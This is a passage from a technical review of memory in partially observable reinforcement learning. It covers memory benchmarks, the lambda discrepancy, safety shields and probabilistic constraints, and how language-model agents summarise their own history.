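The frozen networks did nearly as well as the trained ones, and the frozen LRU came out ahead on two of the three suites. Results were similar on MemoryChain, a test of pure recall in which the agent sees one bit at the start and has to report it after a delay. The trained LRU was perfect for delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU up to 256, and both GRUs up to 128.

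The reservoir effect that Mikulik and colleagues described would explain this, since the trained layers only have to select the useful parts of the random network's activity. Those layers do matter, because the LRU's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 when Wang, He and Jin also froze the layers that mix the memory's outputs. They covered a limited set of tasks and cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting. Still, a good score on these suites is weak evidence that reward has shaped the memory itself.

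A score can also reflect factors other than memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained simulated robots with and without part of the state hidden. Recurrent agents that saw only part of the state often beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. Since the memoryless agents already had all the information they needed, the recurrent agents must have had some other advantage. Network width and the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the scores.

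Tao and colleagues built POBAX, a suite in which every task is "memory-improvable", meaning that an agent does better with more information about the state when other factors are about equal. In the game Battleship, for example, a basic agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A second version sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide. A learned memory should close the gap between the two. On every task in POBAX, the three memory methods tested beat the agent that saw only current observations but fell short of the one with more information. Tao and colleagues left out one maze because it also combined difficult exploration with rare rewards. Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), has adopted the suite.

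Most scores also come from runs no longer than those in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents on 500-step tasks and then ran them for 4,000 steps without further training. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, and it does better if it remembers where they were.

| Memory | Largest size | Doors reached in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Doors per 500 steps after the layout changes |
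|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| GRU | 3 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Growing list of summaries | 3.2 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 |

The four memories perform about equally at 500 steps, but by 4,000 the transformer is far behind two much smaller ones, although it has discarded nothing. In a maze task, the transformer fell to 0.8 goals per 500 steps, compared with 26.6 for the fixed-size summary. By then its context was far longer than any in its training. Clearing its memory before each attempt did not stop the decline, so the accumulated history can't be the whole explanation. An agent may hold a fact in its context and still fail to use it. Even the fixed-size summary recovered after only about a third of the layout changes in Key-to-Door.

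### Aids to training

Training a memory to predict future observations as well as earn reward gives it a richer training signal. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, did this in visual environments such as a 3D maze. One of their methods predicted the next image. Two others used contrastive predictive coding, which trains the memory to pick out the real future observation from a set of decoys. The researchers could read facts about the hidden state, such as the agent's position, from the memories all three methods produced, along with how uncertain those facts were.

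In visually complex environments, the contrastive methods needed to predict several steps ahead and to account for the agent's future actions. The T-maze shows why predicting several steps ahead can help. With one-step prediction, only the last prediction, about what follows the turn, depends on the sign, so the training signal has to travel back along the whole corridor. A prediction made at the start about what the agent will see after 50 moves to the right and a left turn already depends on the sign. The prediction must account for the actions because the agent would see something else if it turned right. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) also conditions its predictions on future actions.

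A privileged critic is another common aid. Many agents train two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In a simulator, the training program has access to the hidden state and can give it to the critic. The critic can then evaluate the actor's actions accurately before the actor has learned to remember anything. After training, the designer discards the critic, and the actor relies on its own memory.

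But a critic given only the hidden state can undervalue gathering information. In the active T-maze, the agent steps left to read the sign and then returns. If the critic receives only the positions of the agent and the reward, its input is the same before and after the detour, so it assigns both moments the same value and the detour appears to waste two steps. The critic should therefore also receive the actor's memory, because reading the sign can change it. This works only once the memory has begun to store the sign.

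Designers can also avoid training the memory by choosing a fixed one. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, use exponential moving averages of past observations. Such a trace has the update

m′ = cm + (1 − c)o

which is a linear recurrent unit with a fixed *c*. They prove limits on the error when an agent estimates values from recorded experience, and show that in certain environments a trace needs far less data than a window. The long corridor with unreliable arrows, described earlier, is a natural fit. A window of 101 arrows can take more than 10³⁰ forms, while a trace with *c* near 1 reduces them to roughly the share that recently pointed left.

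A cue that appears only once is much harder for a trace. With *c* at 0.9, a cue seen 50 steps ago has a weight of about 0.0005. The guarantee covers only value estimates that change gradually with the trace, so a difference that small barely affects them.

### The lambda discrepancy

An agent usually doesn't know whether its memory is good enough. Allen and colleagues propose a test that requires no knowledge of the hidden states. The agent estimates the value of each observation in two ways. The one-step method adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation. The full-return method averages the total reward that followed. A parameter λ blends the two, with λ = 0 giving the one-step method and λ = 1 the full-return method. The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the estimates for two values of λ.

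The one-step method assumes that the present observation determines what to expect next. Both methods agree when this is true and usually disagree otherwise. In an example T-maze, a blue square at the start means the reward is up and a red one means it is down. The agent sees only the colour of its current square. A correct turn earns 1 point, a wrong turn earns nothing, and there is no discounting.

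| How often the agent turns up | Full-return value of blue | Full-return value of red | One-step value of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both colours lead to the same grey corridor, whose average value is 0.5, so the one-step method gives them the same value. The full-return method gives them different values unless the agent goes up exactly half the time. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy between the two methods, almost every policy does.

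The discrepancy can also guide training. Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent agent with two value networks and penalised the squared difference between their estimates, which pushes the memory to store whatever makes the two agree. On Battleship, a partially observed Pac-Man and two sizes of RockSample, the agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than it did without the penalty. The theorems apply to fully learned values, so the measure may be inaccurate early in training.

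The discrepancy can be zero even when the agent needs memory. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check world, the agent sees two colours in turn, then has to go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Either colour alone reveals nothing about the right choice, so every observation has an average return of zero under any policy, and both methods give zero. Adding one bit of memory with a random update rule almost always makes the discrepancy reappear.

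Rare cues produce only a weak signal. In the earlier T-maze with a warning light in 1% of runs, an agent that always turns right has a one-step value of 0.98 at the start, with or without the light. Its full-return value there is −1 with the light and 1 without it. The gap between the two values is large when the light is on, but the average squared gap at the start is only about 0.04 because the light is rare. Averaged over all the observations in a 50-step run, the squared gap is about 0.0008.

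The test also can't detect the loss of a fact that doesn't affect reward, such as the person in the corridor in the extended tiger problem.

### Information that the reward never tests

A high benchmark score has the same limit. Wang, Xue and colleagues went beyond scores by replacing an agent's summary in Key-to-Door with one from a different room. The agent then tended to go where the key had been in that other room, which shows that its choices depended on the summary's contents. This method works only for facts the agent has learned to act on.

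Suppose the first observation in MemoryChain contained a second bit showing whether the user had forbidden some action, but the reward still depended only on the first bit. An agent that remembered both bits for 512 steps and an agent that remembered only the first would both score 100%.

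## Simulated tests of safe action under uncertainty about the state

A designer can require an agent to avoid a particular harm instead of relying on reward to teach it which facts matter. When the state is hidden, the requirement must cover actions that would be harmful in only some of the states the agent might be in.

### Three safety requirements

Researchers state such a requirement in three main ways:

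- Expected-cost limit: every harmful event has a cost, and the expected total cost, calculated before the run starts, must stay below a set amount. A POMDP with this kind of limit is a constrained POMDP.
- Belief limit: the agent may not take an action whose probability of harm under its current belief exceeds a set amount.
- Ban on possible harm: the agent may not take an action that could cause harm in any state consistent with its history, however improbable that state is.

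In the corridor example, there is a 30% chance that a person is standing where the doors swing. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the agent can either walk away or play a round that earns the same reward whether or not the person is there. The policy that earns the most under each requirement then depends on what the agent remembers.

| What the agent remembers | Expected-cost limit | Belief limit | Ban on possible harm |
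|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | Opens a door in 1 episode in 30 | Never opens | Never opens |
| A camera image that is always right | Opens if the corridor is empty, and 1 time in 30 if it is occupied | Opens only if the corridor is empty | Opens only if the corridor is empty |
| A camera image that is wrong 1% of the time | Opens if the image shows nobody, and about 1 time in 42 if it shows a person | Opens only if the image shows nobody | Never opens |

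With the unreliable camera, an image of an empty corridor still leaves a 0.43% chance that someone is there, which is within the belief limit but enough to trigger the ban. The two rules would also differ in the tiger problem if the designer counted meeting the tiger as a harm. Under the belief limit, the agent could open a door once it had heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, when the risk is about 0.5%. Under the ban, it could never open one, because unreliable sounds can't completely rule out the tiger being on either side.

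The belief limit has a different weakness, because it applies to each action separately and small risks add up. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, causes harm at least once in about 63% of runs.

### Averaging over what the agent might observe

The expected-cost limit lets an agent open a door on a person it knows is there, provided it does so rarely. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and give an example in which the agent does not choose at random. A rover must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would incur a cost of 10 in wheel damage, and tunnel B is clear. The limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the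 time.

Entering A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so a plan to enter A regardless of the report has an expected cost of exactly 5 and is allowed. Under this plan, when the sensor reports rocks, the rover still drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky, even though it could have taken a clear one.

Ho and colleagues instead require, at every history, that the expected total cost of past and future actions stay within the original limit. In the corridor, this gives the same answers as the belief limit, but it also counts earlier risks. They compared planners on six small problems. A standard planner for constrained POMDPs broke the stricter condition in 36% to 75% of runs. Their planner never broke it, as the method guarantees. The loss of reward varied widely. Reward fell from 11.98 to 11.77 on one rock-collecting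 task and from 1.61 to 1.03 on a larger version of the tunnels.

Replanning after each observation reduced the violations on five of the six problems, but it was not a reliable substitute, since they still occurred in 31% of runs in the larger tunnels. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) also argues that a cumulative limit averaged over observations can't ensure safety. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) considers enforcing a probability limit from every later belief.

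### How a shield enforces the ban

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices before the agent picks one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning in worlds with hidden states. The paper's shield enforces the ban on possible harm in three steps.

First, it tracks the set *B* of states the agent might be in. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new set is

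B′ = { s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

This is the belief update without the probabilities. It keeps a state if the agent could have reached it from some state in the old set and could have observed *o* there.

Second, before the agent starts, a program finds the sets from which the agent can stay safe. A simple way is to start with a list of all sets that contain no harmful state. The program then deletes a set if every available action might lead, after some possible observation, to a set that is not on the list. It repeats this until no more sets are deleted. Carr and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, which searches for a solution to a list of logical conditions. They also require that the agent can still reach its goal, because a shield that only avoids harm may leave the agent with no permitted action.

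Third, at each step of the run, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a set outside this list.

When a reliable image shows that the corridor is empty, two states are possible, one for each position of the tiger, and the shield permits opening either door. Without the image, four states are possible, and a person is present in two of them. Listening rules out none of the four, so the shield permits only listening and walking away.

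The shield can ignore probabilities because avoiding harm with certainty depends only on which states are possible. This leaves a finite number of sets of possible states to consider, instead of a continuum of beliefs. Even the smallest world in the experiments, with 37 states, has about 137 billion non-empty sets, but the solver computed each shield in 2 to 167 seconds.

### Violations and rewards with a shield

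Carr and colleagues used six grid worlds. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must reach the far corner without running out of power. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must reach a goal without meeting other robots. In Intercept, it must catch a robot before the robot escapes. Rocks is a version of RockSample.

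They trained five kinds of learner, including deep Q-learning and an actor-critic method with an LSTM. The violation counts are for REINFORCE, which makes actions from high-reward episodes more probable. The counts are averages over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training method | Violations during 5,000 episodes of learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
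| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Agents without a shield broke the safety requirement in 63% of their training episodes. Agents with a shield never broke it, which follows from the theorem because the shield's model matched the simulator. The result from gradually phasing out the shield is more informative, because it suggests that the agents had learned to avoid most, but not all, of the blocked actions themselves.

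The shield also often increased reward. In Obstacle, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 with it. A learner with the shield therefore had more successful episodes to learn from. The benefit was small in Evade, where a random agent reached the goal 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, and training with the shield improved the final policy only slightly. In Refuel, the shield reduced reward when episodes were very short. An agent without the shield could often reach the goal within 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent had to turn back and recharge.

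Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) report in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that the share of successful runs after learning was 40% without a shield and 95% with one. Their violation counts with and without a full shield are identical to those in the earlier work, so they should not be treated as a replication.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's main contribution is to divide a large world into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the partial shields allow it. For a version of Obstacle with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. It also produced shields for worlds where the single-shield method ran out of time, including a version of Intercept with 49,235 states. They claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of world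 they can handle, but the largest world they list as solved with partial shields is only about five times as large as the largest solved with a single shield.

### Shields based on learned perception

Carr and colleagues' shield requires information about which observations are possible in each state. If a neural network interprets camera images, almost any mistake may be possible, and observations then rule out hardly any states. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead use a belief limit and estimate the network's error rates from labelled images. They assume that the transition probabilities are known.

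Because a finite sample gives only approximate error rates, they compute a range for each rate. Their most cautious shield, called Envelope, then tracks a range of beliefs. Suppose the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

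and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and must be safe with probability 0.6, Envelope blocks it. A shield that tracked a single belief, using the middle of each range, would put the probability at 0.73 and allow the action.

They tested the shields on a controller trained by deep Q-learning. A run could fail, end safely or become stuck because the shield blocked every action. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must use a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and the error rates come from a real perception network. Their version of Obstacle has 50 states but only three observations. The table gives each shield's results at the setting that produced the fewest failures.

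| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Set of possible states | Not applicable | Nearly all | 1–2% | 98–99% |

In TaxiNet, there was no set of possible states from which the aircraft could be certain of staying safe, so Carr and colleagues' shield blocked almost every run at the start. With Envelope, about half the runs stayed safe without being blocked, but a quarter failed. A shield that samples possible beliefs, and needs less computation than Envelope, failed in 26.5% of runs. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the failure rates have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and Envelope's advantage over the sampling shield is too small to be meaningful.

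Scarbro and Mangal's formal guarantee is weaker than these results. If each action must be safe with probability 0.95, the theorem guarantees only that an aircraft stays safe for 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If a camera was trained on clear days, its error rates in fog may fall outside those ranges.

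A shield with more memory was not always more useful. In CartPole, where each observation nearly identifies the state, all the shields the researchers could run ended 97% to 99% of runs safely at their best settings. In a version of Refuel that hid whether the fuel had run out, the shield based only on the current observation did best, with about 97% of runs ending safely. The shields that tracked beliefs could eliminate failures there, but many more runs then got stuck. Envelope itself was too slow to use in either world.

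*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a perception network that returns a set of states containing the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield works from that set. In Scarbro and Mangal's comparison on TaxiNet, this shield failed in 12.5% of runs at its most cautious setting but was stuck in 85.5%. They attribute the high stuck rate partly to the shield not using the observation history.

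### The shield's separate memory

A shield enforces safety even if the learner forgets. Some of Carr and colleagues' agents received only the current observation, yet with a shield they never broke the safety requirement. The shield stored the set of possible states and updated it using a rule that came from a model instead of from reward, so training couldn't remove facts from the set just because they were irrelevant to reward. For a language-model agent, a similar approach would be to store standing rules outside the text that compaction rewrites.

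Carr and colleagues gave some agents the set of possible states as an extra input but no shield, and these agents still made unsafe choices. In one run of Obstacle, a deep Q-learning agent valued a move south at 784 and a move west at 733, even though it might have been in a column where going south was dangerous. It went south twice and hit a trap. The expected reward had outweighed a possible penalty of 1,000, but a shield would have blocked the move regardless of the reward.

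This protection depends entirely on the model. If the designer of the corridor's shield includes the tiger but leaves out the person, no state in the model is harmful to a person. The shield then lets the agent open a door in every episode and records no violations, even though the agent hits someone in 30% of episodes.

Leaving out a transition has a similar effect. Suppose a person can walk into the corridor after the camera has shown it to be empty, but the model assumes that an empty corridor stays empty. The set of possible states then never again includes one with a person in the corridor, and no sound from the tiger can correct this. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against harm remains valid if the model includes transitions that never happen, as long as the model omits none that do.

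A cautious designer might therefore include every transition that seems possible. But if a person can enter at any moment, the shield will block both doors after the agent listens once, because someone may have entered during that step. A belief limit of 1% would be less restrictive. If the chance of someone entering is 0.1% per step, the agent could listen ten times before the limit ruled out opening a door, but the designer would have to trust the 0.1% figure.

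In the corridor, the agent can always walk away, but a taxiing aircraft may have no action that is safe in every state it might be in. A shield that blocks every action therefore does not necessarily prevent an accident.

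## Experiments on language-model agents that summarise their own history

A shield needs a list of the states an agent might be in, and nobody can write one for an agent that reads email or repairs software. These agents mostly depend on the text they carry from step to step.

### The context as a memory state

When a user asks an agent to fix a bug, the hidden state includes the contents of every file, the programs running on the machine and what the user wants. The actions are commands, and the observations are the text they print. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, model such tasks as POMDPs in which reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the agent succeeded.

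At first, the agent's memory state is the whole transcript. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for shortening the transcript when it gets too long. The software allows 64,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and prompts the model for a summary when fewer than 10,240 remain. The agent then continues from that summary and an exact copy of its last two actions and their results. This can happen up to three times in a run.

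Other systems select some items and drop the rest, or keep text in an external store and retrieve a few entries at each step. An agent with a store acts on the entries it retrieves, so it can confuse two histories even if the store holds the fact that distinguishes them.

Unlike a recurrent network's hidden vector, an agent's summary of its history is text, so a researcher can often find an error by reading it, without training a probe. But the language model that rewrites the summary may reason badly or record something that never happened.

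An agent can recover part of what its summary leaves out by running another command to reread a file, since files on disk are part of the state of the world. It can't recover an omitted remark from the user unless the software has saved the transcript where the agent can read it. The evidence on recovery is indirect. Li and colleagues found that training an agent to write better summaries reduced its tool calls, and they suggest that it had less to look up again. They didn't measure how much an agent can recover from files.

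### Beliefs in plain prose

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) calls a language model twice at each step. In the first call, the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. The first call is the update z′ = f(z, a, o), with the language model as *f*.

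Three models, without further training, used written beliefs in place of their full history on five tasks: Wordle, Mastermind, Twenty Questions, guessing a city and diagnosing a customer's problem. Each task had 40 instances. Success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same model reading its full history. In a control condition, the models wrote beliefs but also kept the history. Where the drop had been large, they generally did better in this condition than with beliefs alone, which suggests that losing the history caused most of the drop.

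The mistakes were often visible in the models' beliefs. For example, a model sometimes assumed that a Mastermind code could not contain repeated digits. If each of the four digits can be anything from 0 to 9, this wrongly rules out 4,960 of the 10,000 possible codes. Bayes' rule could never restore a code whose probability had reached zero, but a language model can revise its belief. The models did so when a result contradicted their beliefs, though sometimes they had already wasted too many turns. A model with the full history could find the mistake earlier and work out the belief again from the start.

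By step 20, the beliefs were on average 21% to 52% as long as the full history, depending on the model. Gemini's were the longest. In Twenty Questions it copied out every answer word for word, so its belief was longer than the history it replaced. It did not do significantly better than DeepSeek R1 did with a compact summary.

Lidayan and colleagues then trained models with a grader that scores each belief directly. A general grader checks how well someone could reconstruct past information from the belief. In a collaborative coding task, training with this grader cut the gap to full-history agents from 21% to 8%. In a number-guessing game, training with a grader designed for the game closed the gap entirely. The general grader is relevant to safety because it can reward a belief for keeping a fact even when the final outcome doesn't depend on that fact.

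These texts are notes about what the agent knows, and they don't have to include how likely anything is. They can still be adequate beliefs in a game such as Mastermind, where a full list of the remaining codes would be enough if every code was equally likely at the start. In the customer-service task, a list of possible faults would not show which fault is most probable.

### Notes on progress

PABU's memory has a more fixed form. It contains the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. In a single call at each step, the model decides whether to save the last observation, then states the current stage, then picks an action. If the stage hasn't changed, the software adds the last action to the list of those already tried, so the agent is less likely to repeat it.

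The request always stays in this memory, so a standing rule in the opening message would survive every update. A rule that arrived later would probably survive only if the model saved it.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model on successful runs in which another language model had labelled which actions were essential, what stage each one belonged to and which observations the agent would need later. On eight environments from the AgentGym suite, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier method. The reported 23.9% improvement is relative; the difference is 15.6 percentage points. PABU did worse than ATLAS in two environments. The scores for the earlier open-source methods came from their original publications, so differences in the underlying models may account for some of the gap. With the older Llama 2 model that one of those methods used, PABU still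 reached 78.2%.

A separate experiment on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, shows how much of the gain came from the memory.

| Memory | Training actions | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Original | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Full history | Only those that advance the task | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Full history | Unhelpful ones replaced by the next useful one | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
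| PABU | Unhelpful ones replaced by the next useful one | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better training actions raised success by 36 points, and changing the memory added 5.5. The smaller memory also halved the number of input tokens. The "belief" that Jiang and colleagues describe resembles a good to-do list, and it works well on tasks that divide into stages. They state that it is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state.

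### Claims marked with degrees of certainty

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that a prose summary usually commits the agent to one version of events. They use one model to maintain the belief and another to act on it. The first model takes the goal, the old belief and the new observation, then writes a list of separate claims, such as "the east exit almost certainly leads to the hallway". Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model receives the goal, these claims and the latest observation.

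Reinforcement learning trains both models together. The acting model receives a reward for finishing the task. The belief model also receives rewards for including new facts, dropping stale ones and matching the simulator's true state, as judged by a larger language model. Like a privileged critic, this judge is available only during training.

Training used one type of text adventure and testing used three, with 200 games of each type. The table gives average success for the two small models.

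| Memory | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, acting model trained | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Seven labels, both models trained | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Two labels, both models trained | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, only the acting model trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Prose summary from an untrained summariser | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the gap of about 34 points between the second and last rows to the certainty labels, but only the labelled version had a belief model that learned along with the acting model. When neither memory learned this way, the gap was about 11 or 12 points. Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered success by 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other, which is better evidence that degrees of certainty help. In the cooking games, however, the larger model did worse with labelled beliefs (69.0%) than with its full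 history (75.5%).

The paper also uses the labels to test calibration, meaning whether claims given a certain probability are true that often. It assigns each label a number, such as 1 for "confirmed" and 0.5 for "possible", and computes the Brier score, the average squared difference between that number and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. On this measure, the labels were still worse than a constant guess of 0.5, although the paper describes 0.28 as well below the 0.25 of chance.

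The numbers assigned to the labels are partly at fault. The prompt defines "unknown" as having no evidence and "doubtful" as having evidence against a claim, yet the scoring gives "unknown" a probability of about 0 and "doubtful" 0.25. Claims marked "unknown" were true 68% of the time in the early steps and 54% in the later ones. Scored as 0, such a claim adds between 0.54 and 0.68 to the average; scored as 0.5, it would add 0.25. The labels at the other end of the scale were reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones being true.

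An agent can therefore treat "confirmed" much like a high probability, but the lower labels are only rough notes. Training may even work against calibration, because it includes a reward for spreading the labels evenly. When the evidence makes nearly every claim certain, accurate labels earn less of that reward. The claims are also separate, so the list has no standard way to express that two uncertain facts depend on each other, for example, that the key is in the kitchen only if the cellar is locked.

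### Competing conclusions with probabilities

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, apply a similar idea to an external store. Their example is an agent whose calls to an online service time out. If the agent stores "the service has failed", it may never try again and so never discover that the service was only busy. Belief Memory stores both explanations, each with a number between 0 and 1.

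A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports and gives each a strength Δ. A new conclusion enters the store with this strength, adjusted if necessary to lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises its number *p* to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with a ceiling of 0.99. This is the noisy-OR rule, which treats every observation as an independent chance to establish the conclusion. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25.

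In the tiger problem, this rule can give results far from those of Bayes' rule. Suppose the model extracts a strength of 0.85 from every sound. After three sounds from the left, "the tiger is on the left" has a strength of 0.99. One sound from the right then cuts it to 0.25 and adds "the tiger is on the right" at 0.85. The correct probability for the left is still 0.97, because there have been two more sounds from the left than from the right. The two stored numbers also add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The rule makes more sense for facts that change, such as where a user works, because the newest report should then count most. The store also keeps the earlier value as a dated entry, which might alert a model that attends to it.

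Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are uncalibrated confidence scores used for ranking and updating. They therefore test convergence by checking whether the true conclusion eventually has the highest score, which it did for 87.7% of 211 selected questions.

LoCoMo is a set of questions about long conversations, with answers scored by their word overlap with a reference answer. Belief Memory averaged 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The best rival, Mem0, averaged 41.0 in its published results and 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it. On ALFWorld, the stores held records of expert runs instead of the agent's own history. Belief Memory succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival and 22.4% for an agent without a store. That result used a store built from half the available records, and success was 58.7% with all of them. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points,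 so the lead over the best rival is uncertain.

Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that most of its benefit came from keeping alternative conclusions in view, and less from the numbers attached to them. Success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when the store kept only the likeliest conclusion for each question, but was 51.8% when it kept all the conclusions and hid their numbers from the agent. The 28.7% may exaggerate the benefit of keeping alternatives, since the best competing method also stored single conclusions and succeeded almost twice as often.

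In all of these experiments, an agent can fail because its belief is wrong or because it uses a correct one poorly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) is designed to isolate the second problem. The researchers write the possible states and the belief update by hand for simple text games, then let an unmodified language model query the resulting belief in ordinary language. They can then test whether access to a belief improves decisions without the agent having to learn one first.

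### The cost of a smaller context

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. One test has 200 tasks in which the agent makes a series of calls to software tools, and later requests refer back to earlier ones. When the text exceeds a set budget, the software cuts the early history but keeps the current request and whatever the memory method supplies. MemAgent and MemoBrain are the two methods that compress the recent history.

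| Context budget (tokens) | No added memory | Best of 15 methods | MemAgent | MemoBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28.5% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| 32,000 | 35.5% | 49.5% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| 64,000 | 45.3% | 53.1% | 47.4% | 40.5% |
| 128,000 | 39.5% | 48.0% | 37.0% | 39.0% |

The best method's advantage is about 14 points at the two smaller budgets and about 8 at the two larger ones. Picking the best of 15 methods after seeing the results overstates the advantage a designer could expect, but it makes sense that the advantage shrinks at larger budgets, because a memory adds less when the history still fits.

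The jump at 64,000 tokens comes from one of the four task groups, vehicle control, where nearly every method scores far higher than at any other budget. Some of those scores, such as 73.2%, cannot be a share of the group's 50 tasks, so they may contain an error. Without this group, success with no added memory rises steadily from 25% to 38%, and the best method's advantage is 12, 15, 9 and 8 points.

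Compression did worst at a budget of 16,000 tokens, where an agent would seem to need it most. Both compressing methods scored slightly below an agent that lost its early history, by 2.5 and 3.5 points, though with 200 tasks these gaps could easily be chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend on exact details, such as the arguments of an earlier call, which a summary tends to lose. The best method at this budget, ReasoningBank, instead supplies reusable strategies for carrying out tasks.

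Memory methods also performed poorly when a later fact replaced an earlier one. When the answer depended on a single fact, the model answered 65% of questions correctly with the text in its context and at most 54% with any of the memory methods. When the answer required combining several facts, the figures were 10% and 7%.

### Training with summaries in the loop

Most summarisers have not been trained on the results of the work that follows their summaries. Li and colleagues first measured how much the choice of summariser matters. They used the same model to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with tests, and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate was 49.0% with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5% with the best.

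Li and colleagues then trained a single model to do both jobs. Every summary shares the final reward of its run, so one that omits a crucial error message tends to receive a lower reward. Compaction splits a run into pieces, and a simple method would place the final reward at the end of each piece, as though an early summary had led to success at once. They instead give a piece less credit the more text the model wrote after it. Without this correction, success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

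The next table gives results for the larger of their two models, GLM-4.5-Air. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks on a computer's command line.

| Training | Compaction in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| No further training | Yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | No | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| Without compaction | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
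| With compaction, but no reward for summaries | Yes | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and a reward for summaries | Yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |

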